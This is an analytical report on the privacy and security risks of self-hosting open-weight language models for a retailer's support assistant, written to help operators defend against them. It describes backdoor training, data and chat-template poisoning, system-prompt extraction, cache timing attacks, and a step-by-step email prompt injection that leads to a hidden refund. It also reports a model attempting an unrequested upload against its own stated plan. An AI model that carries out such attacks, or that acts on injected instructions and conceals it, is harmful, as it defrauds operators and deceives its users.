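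The change takes almost no effort, but it protects only what customers wrote. The model still learns the staff's replies, which may include sentences like "we have sent the new kettle to 14 Mill Lane". The retailer should therefore also replace names, addresses and order numbers with placeholders before training. Automatic tools will miss some of them, so someone has to check a sample by hand.

Deduplication, which removes repeated passages from the training data, takes little work and makes memorisation less likely. For emails, it could begin with deleting the quoted thread below each message. A model can still memorise an unusual passage that it saw only a few times. Training for fewer passes over the data also helps, but the model performs somewhat worse if it hasn't yet learned the task.

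Differential privacy is the only one of these remedies with a mathematical guarantee. The training program limits how much any single example can change the weights and adds random noise to each adjustment. Suppose *D* and *D*′ are two datasets that differ by one record, *M* is the training process, and *S* is any set of models that might result. The process is differentially private if

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

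Here δ is a very small allowance for failure, and ε sets the strength of the guarantee. If ε is close to zero, training with a given ticket produces almost the same range of models as training without it, so nobody can learn much about that ticket from the model. At ε = 4, including the ticket can make an outcome up to about 55 times as likely, and at ε = 100 the guarantee is practically meaningless.

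Zhang and colleagues used differential privacy when training Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems. The average extraction score fell from 50.9% to about 1% at every setting from ε = 4 to ε = 100. But the model's accuracy on a maths test also fell, from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%, and training took about 50% more time and memory.

Oddly, a nearly meaningless privacy guarantee protected the data as well as a fairly strong one. Perhaps the noise and limits kept the model from learning much from the examples, so there was little to extract. A support assistant might lose less performance, since imitating a polite reply is easier than solving equations, but the experiment didn't test that. The retailer would also have to treat all of one customer's tickets as a single record. Otherwise the guarantee would cover each of the six emails about the kettle separately, but not the address that appears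 in all of them.

### System prompts and retrieved records

The system prompt isn't in the weights, but a customer may be able to get the model to repeat it. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested how well common defences prevent this. They did the work at Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such defences, and the University of Michigan. They put three invented secrets, including a login token and a database access code, into a system prompt. A second model then made ten attempts per round to extract them, rewriting the partly successful attempts for the next round.

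Most of the defences were tested on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. Rules in the prompt such as "never reveal credentials" lasted 49 rounds before a serious leak. Marking the system prompt as having priority over the user lasted 247 rounds, and repeating the security rules at the start and end of the prompt lasted 277. In a separate test with default safety settings and no added defences, all three secrets were extracted from Gemini and GPT-5.4 within 10 rounds and from Claude Sonnet 4.6 within 300. All three are closed models, so renting one would not have kept the prompt secret.

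According to the study's summary, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, but this is true only of defences used alone. Against the combined defences, only 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted anything, and the worst leak contained none of the three secrets. Layering weak defences seems to have helped considerably, at least over that many attempts.

An output filter, ordinary code that blocks any reply containing a piece of the system prompt, was the only defence with no recorded leaks when used alone. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (They describe six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000, so the total may count only one of the two configurations.) The filter and the scoring program both looked for exact matches. If the model had encoded a secret or spelled it backwards, the filter would have let it through and the scorer would have recorded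 no leak. The filter is useful against direct copying, but the score of zero partly reflects this method of counting.

The retailer can avoid most of this trouble by keeping passwords and access codes out of the prompt. The code that calls the refund system can hold these credentials without passing them to the model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise treating a prompt as configuration that someone may recover. If a customer then extracts the prompt and learns that the assistant must be polite and can't refund more than the order cost, the leak does little harm.

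Leaks of retrieved records are more serious, and a customer may obtain these records without jailbreaking the model. Suppose the retailer has put all its past tickets in one searchable index, and a customer asks where order 1182 was sent. The search finds the ticket for that order, which belongs to somebody else, and adds it to the prompt, so the model gives the customer the correct address. A model that resisted every attack in the Cisco studies would do the same.

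A web application can prevent one customer from extracting another's records by checking permissions before the search returns anything. The application already has the logged-in customer's identity, so it can restrict the search to that customer's records and the public documents. Other customers' records then never reach the model, so no message can extract them. A system prompt instruction to discuss only the customer's own orders is a poor substitute, because the model still receives the other records and may reveal them.

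This check takes some engineering work, because the index must record who may see each document and someone has to update that record when permissions change. A retailer with two kinds of document can do this in an afternoon, but a company that indexes every employee's files may find it much harder. Even with the check, a hijacked assistant acting for someone with wide access could send out anything that person may read.

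### Timing leaks from a shared cache

A customer may also learn about another customer's messages from how quickly the server replies. A model has to process the whole prompt before it writes its first word, but the inference engine caches intermediate results, so the model can skip any opening it has already processed. This saves a lot of work at the retailer, where every prompt starts with the same instructions and tool descriptions.

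*Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) measured how much time caching saves for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a data-centre graphics card. With a shared opening of 2,119 tokens, the first token of the reply took 149.6 milliseconds when the server had to process the whole prompt and 32.8 milliseconds when the opening was in the cache. An attacker can exploit that difference by guessing how someone else's prompt began, sending the guess and timing the reply. A fast reply suggests that the text was already in the cache.

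Guessing free text this way is infeasible on a recent version of vLLM, which stores the cache in blocks of 16 tokens by default and reuses a block only if all 16 match. Addagada puts the number of possible blocks at about 10^83. A form or template is much easier to guess because the attacker already knows everything except one field. An eight-digit account number leaves 10^8 possibilities, and checking whether a particular account was active recently takes a single request.

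One request is unlikely to be enough in practice. The 117-millisecond saving came from skipping more than 2,000 tokens. If the server has already cached the template for everyone, a correct guess at the account number might skip only one more block, saving less than a millisecond at the rate Addagada measured. The difference becomes large only if a long stretch of predictable text follows the secret.

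A guess also has to match the other customer's prompt from the first token. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who guesses the customer's name and account number, which a support assistant much like the retailer's adds to each prompt. But if the application always puts the logged-in customer's details before the message, the attacker's prompts begin with the attacker's name and can't match anyone else's beyond that point. The attack becomes possible again if outsiders can send complete prompts straight to the model server, or if a customer's message directly follows text that everyone shares.

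Pennas and colleagues found that the time difference was easiest to detect when prompts shared a long opening, the model was large and the server was handling few simultaneous requests. It was negligible for a model with half a billion parameters, and under heavy load it nearly disappeared for models of every size they tested. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) measured the effect of load on a live vLLM server with real users. A cached prompt was faster than an uncached one in 79% of paired tests under the server's usual traffic, but in only 63% once two extra programs were sending requests, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

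An attacker could repeat the test and take a majority vote. By Abu Bakar's formula, nine independent tests would raise accuracy from 63% to about 80%. Repetition is awkward because the attacker's first guess goes into the cache and makes the next reply fast whether or not the guess was right. The attacker has to wait for the server to discard that guess, or flood the server with other requests to push it out. A quiet server would be a better target than a busy one, but Abu Bakar does not recommend traffic as a defence.

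Security databases seem to regard the problem as minor. GitLab's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025) lists it as a potential timing flaw in vLLM, and Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-46570 vllm* rates it low in severity and lists versions before 0.9.0 as affected. The low rating seems about right for a shop, but a clinic whose staff fill in the same form for every patient has more reason to worry. Addagada cites an earlier attack that recovered the patient's disease from 62% of structured medical prompts.

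The standard remedy is to give each user a separate cache. In vLLM, the application can attach a secret value, or salt, to each request, and only requests with the same salt share cached results. The retailer has to turn this feature on. Separate caches slow responses because the server must process the retailer's long instructions again for each customer. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) found that separating users raised the typical wait for the first token by about 45% for a 14-billion-parameter model at moderate load, and several-fold for smaller models under heavier load. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim in vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* documentation that the feature "offers protection without compromising performance".

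Several researchers have tried to reduce the slowdown caused by giving each user a separate cache. Pennas and colleagues let users share a cache until the pattern of reuse looks suspicious, then isolate only the text involved. Their system replied up to 30% faster than one with fully separate caches. Yan and Zhang keep one shared cache and count how many different continuations people try after a sensitive opening. When the count gets too high, the server delays its replies so that cached and uncached prompts look alike. This should stop an attacker who has to try thousands of guesses. But as Yan and Zhang acknowledge, the server doesn't disguise its replies to the first few guesses, so the method offers little protection against an attacker who needs only one.

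Addagada's proposal suits the retailer better. The server would share the cache for the common instructions and separate users only from the point where their prompts differ. Addagada estimates that this would keep 93% of the time saved by caching for a 2,000-token shared opening, but calculated that figure rather than measuring it. vLLM's salt can't do this because it applies from the start of the prompt. The retailer can get much the same effect by putting the shared instructions first, then the customer's account number, then the conversation. All customers then share the cached instructions, but none can test guesses about another's conversation, because their prompts already differ at the account number.

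Some applications also cache finished answers and reuse them when a new question is similar enough. A salt doesn't protect these answers, because it doesn't make two questions less similar. The retailer would need to store each customer's answers separately or cache only answers to general questions, such as how long delivery takes.

### What running the model in-house protects

Self-hosting keeps customers' messages from a model provider, but it doesn't protect them from the retailer's other customers, who use the same chat window regardless of who runs the model. A search that ignores permissions leaks the same records whether the model is open or closed, and three closed models leaked their system prompts in tests by Deep and colleagues.

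Caching doesn't clearly favour either a hosted service or the retailer's own server. According to Pennas and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek also reuse cached prompts in their hosted services. If a provider shared its cache between client companies, people at those other companies could attack the retailer, and the retailer would have to take the provider's word that the cache isn't shared. On its own server, the retailer can check the setting, but only if it knows the setting exists.

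Fine-tuning an open-weight model carries an added risk because the model's creator might have planted a backdoor to extract the training data. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the creator needed thousands of messages to recover some of that data. A company that fine-tunes a hosted model normally uploads all of its training data to the provider, but the provider has signed a contract and the company can sue it. The company has no such contract with a developer on another continent who gave the model away.

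Because the retailer hosts the model itself, it also holds logs that a provider might otherwise have kept. These logs help it catch attackers, but they contain the same complaints and addresses as the tickets, so they need restricted access and a deletion date.

Self-hosting probably improves privacy for a retailer that checks permissions at retrieval and doesn't train on raw support tickets. The second condition matters more because the retailer can limit each customer to their own records in a database, but every customer uses the same weights. The retailer could use cleaned tickets to teach the assistant how to write a reply and keep the facts about each customer in the database. If a customer asks for their data to be erased, the retailer can delete those rows. Reliably removing a ticket from the weights would require retraining from the downloaded model without that ticket.

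## Tampered model files and exposed servers

The retailer gets both the model file and the software that runs it from strangers. Either can make the system insecure before a customer sends a message, even if the model is well trained to refuse harmful requests. Someone may have altered the file so that the model misbehaves when it receives a certain trigger, or so that the computer that loads it runs malicious code. The software may accept requests from anyone on the internet.

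### How a model learns a backdoor

A model learns a backdoor from examples, as it learns everything else. An attacker starts with ordinary training examples, each with a request *x* and a good reply *y*. In some of them the attacker adds a trigger *t* to the request and swaps the good reply for a harmful one, *y*′. Training then adjusts the weights to make this total as small as possible:

−Σ log *p*(*y* | *x*) − Σ log *p*(*y*′ | *x* + *t*)

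The first sum covers the clean examples and the second covers the poisoned ones. Each sum falls as the model gives the listed replies a higher probability. Since the two kinds of request differ only in the trigger, both sums can be low only if the model's reply depends on whether the trigger is present. The attacker needs the clean examples to keep the model's behaviour normal when the trigger is absent.

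Ordinary testing misses a backdoor because the test questions don't contain the trigger, and without it the model behaves normally. A tester who suspects a backdoor has to guess the trigger. If it consists of two words from the 10,000 most common, there are 100 million ordered pairs, and trying them all at one per second would take more than three years. The tester also has to recognise the bad behaviour, and a slightly wrong tool call is easy to miss.

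Planted behaviour can stay hidden when its trigger is absent. The LessWrong post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes models that researchers trained to stop refusing harmful requests when a one-token trigger was present. Most of the models showed no sign of the change without the trigger. With it, they also complied with harmful requests from collections that the attack training hadn't used.

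A backdoor's trigger can also be a concept, which the model recognises from many small cues, rather than a fixed phrase. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher at the security company AISLE planted the same concept-triggered backdoor in five models. Such triggers are harder to train, but a defender has no particular string to search for.

### A backdoor for under $50

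On 6 October 2026 a security company published the results of building such a model and connecting it to a real coding agent. ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* takes its title from abliterated models because they are the most popular reason for downloading edited weights, but any edited model could carry the same backdoor. (ProjectDiscovery sells security testing software.)

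ProjectDiscovery fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 625 examples of tool use, 125 of them poisoned, and ran the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When the trigger appeared, the model made the agent fetch and run a script that sent the project's credentials to a server the company controlled. The model produced the malicious tool call on all 50 prompts with the trigger and the correct call on all 50 without it. This version cost about $8 to train, and the whole project cost less than $50.

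The model tended to fetch a malicious script from a particular web address. The script was not in the model file, so a virus scanner would have found nothing malicious there. Whoever controlled the address could also change the script months after a company had installed the model.

ProjectDiscovery had first tested the attack on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With 15 poisoned examples out of 1,500 in the training data, the backdoor fired 75% to 98% of the time across three training runs, and the model still chose the right tool for 99% to 100% of clean requests. With 75 poisoned examples (5%), the backdoor fired 99% to 100% of the time.

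Fifty trials are enough to show that the 7B backdoor was reliable under the test conditions. If it fired only 94% of the time, the chance of 50 successes in a row would be 0.94^50, or about 5%, so the true rate is probably higher. But the experiment doesn't establish how well the backdoor would stay hidden in heavy use. A model that went wrong on one clean request in 20 would still have an 8% chance of passing all 50 clean prompts, and its errors would soon be noticed in a support assistant that handles thousands of conversations a day.

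The trials also can't show that the backdoor would work elsewhere. ProjectDiscovery trained the model with Codex's system prompt and its 11 tools, which an attacker can do because many developers use the same agent. The retailer's prompt and refund function are private, so an attacker who wanted a model to issue refunds when triggered would have to guess how the retailer's tools work or settle for a vaguer behaviour. Popular coding agents are probably easier targets for this attack than a custom support assistant.

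### Poisoned training data

ProjectDiscovery edited a finished model, but an attacker could also publish poisoned text and wait for a developer to train on it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant as models and their training data grow. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed share of the data, which would put the largest models out of reach. The team, which included researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data included up to 500 poisoned documents in which a trigger preceded gibberish.

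With 250 planted documents, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work assumed an attacker would need 0.1%, which would have meant planting about 155,000 documents of the same length.

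A model that outputs gibberish is a nuisance, but teaching it to leak credentials may take more examples because that behaviour is more complicated. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. These results suggest that poisoning through the web is much easier than people had thought, but they don't show that anyone could steal data that way.

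The attack's success in fine-tuning also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when it saw a trigger, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the success rate. ProjectDiscovery cites the paper to explain why its own attack needed so few examples, but comparing its two models doesn't test the claim, because the larger one, which needed more poisoned examples, also had a harder task, with 11 tools instead of two.

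A dishonest customer might try a similar attack through the retailer's support tickets. In all these experiments, though, the attacker wrote both the trigger and the bad reply. The customer would have to get the retailer's staff to write the reply, perhaps by using the same odd phrase in dozens of claims that ended in a refund. The model might then learn to associate the phrase with refunds. Nobody seems to have tested this attack, but removing near-identical tickets before training, which also reduces memorisation, should make it harder.

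### A backdoor in a model's memory

Some new models store part of their knowledge in a large look-up table. A short run of tokens determines which rows the model retrieves, and a gate decides how much of the retrieved information enters its calculations. In simplified form, the model's internal state *h* becomes

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

where *v* is a value computed from the retrieved rows and α, between 0 and 1, is the gate's setting. This design lets a model store more knowledge without doing much more computation for each token. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, showed that it also gives an attacker a convenient place to put a backdoor, because a trigger phrase always retrieves the same rows.

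The researchers, from Pillar Security and Fujitsu, attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters released in August 2026. They changed only the parts that process and gate the retrieved information, which make up 0.019% of the model's parameters. They trained one altered copy for each of two collections of harmful requests and compared each copy with the original, with and without the trigger. The table shows how often each version gave real help with a harmful request.

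| Model and prompt | HarmBench, 115 requests | AdvBench, 50 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original, with trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

Neither the trigger phrase nor the alteration had much effect alone. A human reviewer of the altered models' replies to the trigger disagreed with the automatic judge in 2 of 165 cases. On 100 ordinary factual questions, an altered model answered 84 correctly and the original answered 87, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

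Every request in the table was wrapped in a jailbreak that rarely worked on the original model, and even with the backdoor, about half of the HarmBench requests failed. The backdoor removed refusals but did not steal anything. For a shop assistant, it is roughly as bad as a jailbreak that works for someone who knows the secret phrase. However, the researchers also built a tiny model that only chose among five tools. It chose the attacker's tool 96.6% of the time with the trigger and 0.1% of the time without it. Restoring the clean memory values cut the attack's success rate to 0.15%, so the attack worked through the memory.

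A company that checked only the main weights would have accepted the altered Qwen model as genuine. Checking the look-up table as well would not have helped, because the researchers left every entry in it unchanged. Checks therefore have to cover the whole model file.

### What a signature proves

The simplest check uses a hash, a short number calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different hash, so the retailer can calculate the hash of its download and compare it with the one the developer published. But if the hash appears on the same page as the file, an attacker who takes over the page can replace both. A digital signature solves that problem. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed it.

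A model usually comes as several files, including weights, settings and a tokenizer. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, recommends signing a single list of all the files' hashes. The operator should check the signature after downloading the model and ideally again just before loading it into memory. If everything matches, nobody, including the website that distributed the files, has changed them since the developer signed them. Fogel and colleagues wrote such a checker, and it accepted the original Qwen model and rejected their altered copy.

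A valid signature doesn't show that the model is sound. If poisoned web pages got into the training data, or an employee planted a backdoor before signing, the developer will sign the bad model and every signature check will pass. CoSAI advises developers to sign as early as possible, since an insider could otherwise tamper with a model between training and publication. Developers can also sign statements about how they made a model or how it scored on a test. The signature proves who made the claim, but the operator still has to decide whether to believe it.

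A case from October 2026 shows the limits of model signatures. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reported that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to produce hackable code when asked to write an application for a US defence contractor. A signature would have confirmed only that the model came from Alibaba, which was never in doubt. The difference in the code could come from a deliberate backdoor or from unintended patterns in the training data.

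The other episode involved Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the same model that Fogel and colleagues attacked. Wes (2026) reports in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that the AI company Cohere asked the model to write a rule for detecting attacks, but it instead tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud address, although it had written in its visible reasoning that it would use no tools. Cohere's sandbox blocked the connection. Check Point, which also sells security products, replayed the moment 64 times (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). Replays can show how often a model does something but not whether anyone taught it to, and the backdoor remained a hypothesis, as Wes's title indicates.

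The retailer should also sign its own version of the model, because the developer's signature no longer matches once the retailer fine-tunes or compresses the download. Checking the new signature each time the server starts would reveal whether an intruder had replaced the file.

### Hostile code and hidden instructions in the file

Opening a model saved in pickle, Python's traditional format for saved data, can give an attacker control of the computer. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, which a program carries out when it loads the file, and an attacker can add their own. Safetensors, a newer format, holds only numbers and a description of how they are arranged. Hugging Face scans uploads for dangerous pickle files, and CoSAI mentions a ban on pickle as a possible company rule.

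Another popular format, GGUF, stores the weights, settings and chat template in a single file. The template is a small program that assembles the model's input. Until a fix in May 2024, an attacker could use the template to run code on a computer that loaded the file with llama-cpp-python, a widely used tool for running GGUF models. The fix prevents this, but a malicious template can still alter the model's input to manipulate its output.

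In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added a few lines to the chat templates of 18 open-weight models without changing the weights. When a chosen phrase appeared in the user's message, the modified template added an instruction to the system prompt, where the user couldn't see it. Without the phrase, the template produced exactly the same text as the original. A hidden instruction to give subtly wrong answers cut the models' average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack that also requires no training.

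The trigger can be text that users naturally type or see. In one demonstration, it was wording on an ordinary checkout page. A shopping agent with an altered template sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server in all four trials, then completed the purchase as usual. On AgentDojo, a standard test of agents, altered templates made gpt-oss-20b carry out the attacker's task 69% of the time and Qwen3 8B 19% of the time. The Qwen model often reached its length limit while reasoning, or its reasoning covered only the user's task, so its lower figure doesn't mean that it detected the attack.

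Hugging Face's security scans did not flag the altered files that the researchers uploaded. This matters because developers usually release full-size weights and leave volunteers to make the compressed GGUF versions that many people run, and a developer's signature doesn't cover those versions. The retailer can avoid the problem by downloading the original and compressing it itself. If it uses someone else's version, it can compare the template, which is readable text, line by line with the developer's. Fogel and colleagues warn that a platform checking every file this way would get many false alarms from legitimate changes, but a company with one model can look into each difference.

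By November 2026 attackers were using altered templates in real attacks. Düzgün (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November and found five malicious ones, with a total of 2,428 downloads. Only GGUF files were involved, and the site had 226,310 GGUF repositories (Faisal, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, 2026), so about one in 45,000 of those was malicious.

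Two of the five had a Windows program for controlling a computer remotely attached to the end of the model file, where the software that loads models never looks. The attacker uploaded them on 22 and 24 November and rewrote their templates on the 26th. From then on, the model began its answers with a command that would unpack and start the hidden program if the user ran it. In the other three repositories, a trigger phrase made the template insert a fake system message telling an agent to download and run a script. (Safetensors files can't hide a program at the end in this way, because the loader rejects leftover data, but they can come with an altered template.)

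The retailer's customers would have been fairly safe from the hidden program, because the command reads it from the model file, which customers don't have. An employee trying the model on a Windows laptop would have been at risk. The change of template also shows why a company should record the hash of the version it tested. Anyone who approved one of these models on 25 November and downloaded it again two days later would have received a different version.

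Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. One of the files was still available that day from Ollama's library, with 173 downloads, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). KIberblick matched the file by the hash Ollama listed, without downloading the model. There may be more than five tampered repositories, because Düzgün's scan looked for suspicious templates and hidden data and would not have found a backdoor in the weights like ProjectDiscovery's.

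### Model servers without a password

Software for running models is often designed for personal computers with a single user. Ollama's API, for instance, requires no password by default. This is harmless while only programs on the same machine can reach the API, but dangerous when someone opens it to a network so that colleagues can use the model.

The 320,102 services that Hou and colleagues found on the public internet on 20 April 2025 included many Ollama servers, 37,242 copies of the chat interface Open WebUI, and 6,077 copies of vLLM. About 112,000 of the services were in the United States, and Amazon's cloud hosted 88,257. The researchers used a search engine for internet-connected devices, which recognises a product by details such as its page title. The count would include a well-protected service with a login page, so it doesn't measure how many of the services outsiders can use.

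In *Exploring and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities in Self-Hosted LLM Services*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found 71,249 self-hosted LLM services across 16 products. They sent requests to these services and checked whether the replies contained real content or only error messages. Of the services that responded, 75% accepted requests without authentication. For Dify, a tool for building AI applications, 60.6% could be accessed with the default login details.

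An outsider who reaches an open Ollama server can replace a model with one that has the same name but a different system prompt. Anyone who then uses that model on the server gets the attacker's version. Liu and colleagues found 97% of Ollama targets vulnerable to this kind of attack.

These scans are weak evidence about companies like the retailer. Liu and colleagues note that established businesses usually keep such services behind a firewall or on a private network, while individuals, research groups and startups often skip that step to start quickly. Many of the exposed servers may do nothing important. A Cisco scan they cite found more than 1,100 exposed Ollama servers, but only 214 had a model running and ready to respond. Still, a company that secures its main system may have a forgotten test server, perhaps with a copy of the model trained on old tickets.

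A password doesn't help if the software itself has a security flaw. Hou and colleagues mention a 2024 flaw that let attackers run code on Ollama servers and another that let them upload arbitrary files to Open WebUI. An operator that installs updates should have fixed these older flaws by now, but researchers keep finding others. Liu and colleagues' work led to seven new entries in the public catalogue of software flaws, four rated critical. They told the affected companies first and reported the flaws to the catalogue after an inadequate response, so an operator can't assume that a fix will exist when a flaw becomes public.

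### What a closed model would change

A company that rents a closed model never downloads the file, so a third party can't alter it in transit. The provider handles the risks from pickle files, tampered templates and server vulnerabilities. It can make mistakes too, but it has a security team and one system to protect, while each self-hosting company has to manage these risks itself. This is a sound argument against open weights, but these are also the risks an operator can do the most to reduce, by getting the model from its developer, checking the signature where there is one, and keeping the server off the public internet.

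Poisoned training data threatens both open and closed models, since developers of both collect text from the web. Souly and colleagues also planted their fine-tuning backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service for customers. A dishonest employee at either kind of developer could plant a backdoor too. Customers of a closed model can't examine its weights for a backdoor, although doing so doesn't yet reveal much.

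A company that rents a hosted model may still run some of the same exposed software. Open WebUI works with hosted GPT models as well as with Ollama, and leaving it open to the internet puts the company's conversations at risk with any model. A database with a default password is also a risk regardless of the model.

No public report appears to describe a tampered language model harming a company's production service. The November files came closest, but Düzgün's title counts downloads as "victims", and one person may account for several downloads. Cohere's sandbox stopped the Qwen upload, and the other cases were experiments. The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring, because a good backdoor is hard to notice and a company that found one might not disclose it.

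Exposed servers are a better-documented danger than tampered model files. Before spending a week looking for hidden triggers, the retailer should take a few minutes to check whether its model server responds to requests from outside the company's network.

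## Prompt injection against agents built on open-weight models

Even if the retailer's model file is genuine and outsiders can't reach the server, the assistant still reads text that outsiders wrote, including product pages, reviews and support emails. Anyone who can add text to one of these sources can attempt a prompt injection.

### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

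The system prompt *s*, the user's request *u* and any document *d* that a tool has fetched reach the model as one sequence of tokens. All of them affect the probability that it calculates for each possible next token:

*p*(next token | *s*, *u*, *d*, reply so far)

Role markers are tokens, and the model learned in training how much weight to give them. The model's computation does not prevent words in a document the agent reads from affecting which tool the model calls.

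The retailer wouldn't want to block that influence completely. If a customer emails to say that order 1182 arrived broken, the model has to copy the order number from the email into the call that looks up the order. The model should take facts from the email and ignore any commands, but one sentence can contain both. A customer who writes "please send the replacement to my new address" is giving a fact and an instruction, and may be attempting fraud.

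Researchers usually set this difficulty aside. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) assume that the agent already knows which parts of its input to trust and should ignore any instructions in the rest. This assumption works for an assistant that summarises web pages, but a support assistant has to act on customers' requests, so the retailer would first have to decide which requests in an email the assistant should follow.

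Early work looked at attacks in which users typed the hostile instructions themselves. According to Deep and colleagues, Perez and Ribeiro first studied this systematically in 2022. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues extended the idea to instructions hidden in content that an application retrieves from outside sources, which they called indirect prompt injection.

### From a customer's email to an unauthorised refund

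Suppose the retailer's staff also use the assistant to help them read the support inbox. A customer emails a complaint about a toaster and adds a passage that looks like an internal note approving a refund. The next morning, an employee asks the assistant to summarize the overnight emails. This is an injection and not a jailbreak because the employee is the user and the customer only wrote an email that the assistant reads.

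| Step | What happens | What could stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The email arrives | The application stores it with the other support mail | A filter that spots the false note and sets the email aside |
| 2. A tool fetches the email | The application adds its text to the model's input | Code that labels the text as untrusted and removes special tokens |
| 3. The model picks its next action | It treats the note as an instruction and writes a refund call | Training to ignore instructions in documents |
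| 4. The surrounding program receives the call | It prepares to run the refund with the retailer's credentials | A rule that summarising sessions can't issue refunds, or a check that someone has returned the toaster |
| 5. The payment goes out | The customer receives the money | A requirement that an employee approve it first |
| 6. The assistant replies | The employee sees an ordinary summary that omits the refund | An alert from the payment log, in time to recover the money |

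The choice of model matters mainly at step 3. At step 4, the refund code can detect that no toaster has been returned, regardless of the email's contents. A limit on refund size would help less, because the customer could still keep the toaster and get its full price back.

### Scoring attacks and useful work together

An agent can look secure because it fails at most tasks. *DefenseComposer* (2026) tested the small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B without any defence, and none of the injections succeeded. But the model also completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks without an attack. In one recorded failure, it wrote a loose plan where the software expected a structured tool call, so no tool ran.

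AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich, measures both security and usefulness. According to CAISI, it simulates four settings (an office workspace, travel booking, Slack and banking), each with its own tools. Each test pairs an ordinary task from the user with a hostile task hidden in the data. Researchers report how many ordinary tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes during one, and how often the hostile task succeeds.

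That failure occurred in a task where the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and follow its instructions. A model that ignored every instruction in a document would fail this task even without an attacker.

### CAISI's hijacking tests

CAISI calls these attacks agent hijacking. In its September 2025 evaluation, it exposed agents to malicious instructions in a simulated environment. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials. CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents built on the US frontier models. In one of the hostile tasks, according to Ticong, DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the US models.

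As with its jailbreak results, CAISI didn't say whether the US figure included the open-weight gpt-oss, so the gap can't show how much openness matters.

The July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 used a private benchmark called HijackEval, in which agents work with invented emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI combined 31 public attacks with four hostile tasks and delivered them through each of these three routes. For every model, task and route, it picked the attack that worked best on one set of scenarios and tested it on another, as a real attacker might. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

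CAISI then had an automated system develop attacks tailored to each model, in five separate runs. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models, which included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, but fewer than the closed US models. This second test covered only one hostile task and one attack route. As in the jailbreak part of the assessment, only the closed models had extra safeguards, so part of their advantage may come from those safeguards rather than the models themselves.

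### Thirteen models facing the same attackers

A public competition run by the security company Gray Swan comes closer to a fair comparison, because the organisers asked providers to switch off any extra filters. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, 8,648 of which succeeded. The models came from the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 generations, so all are about a year old.

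In one scenario, a user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review, and the attacker controls the text of an existing review. The attacker has to make the assistant post a one-star review and tell the user it posted a five-star one. Most scenarios required both the harmful action and a reply that concealed it. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which action to aim for, so their task was easier than that of an attacker emailing an unfamiliar retailer.

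Closed models had both the lowest and the highest attack success rates, at 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate for the open-weight Kimi K2, with reasoning on, was 4.8%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 39% chance of at least one success in ten attempts against Kimi K2 or a hundred against Claude Opus 4.5.

Gray Swan later tested every model in the competition and two others by replaying a selection of up to 2,679 successful attacks.

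| Model | Weights | Replayed attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Open | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | Closed | 51% |
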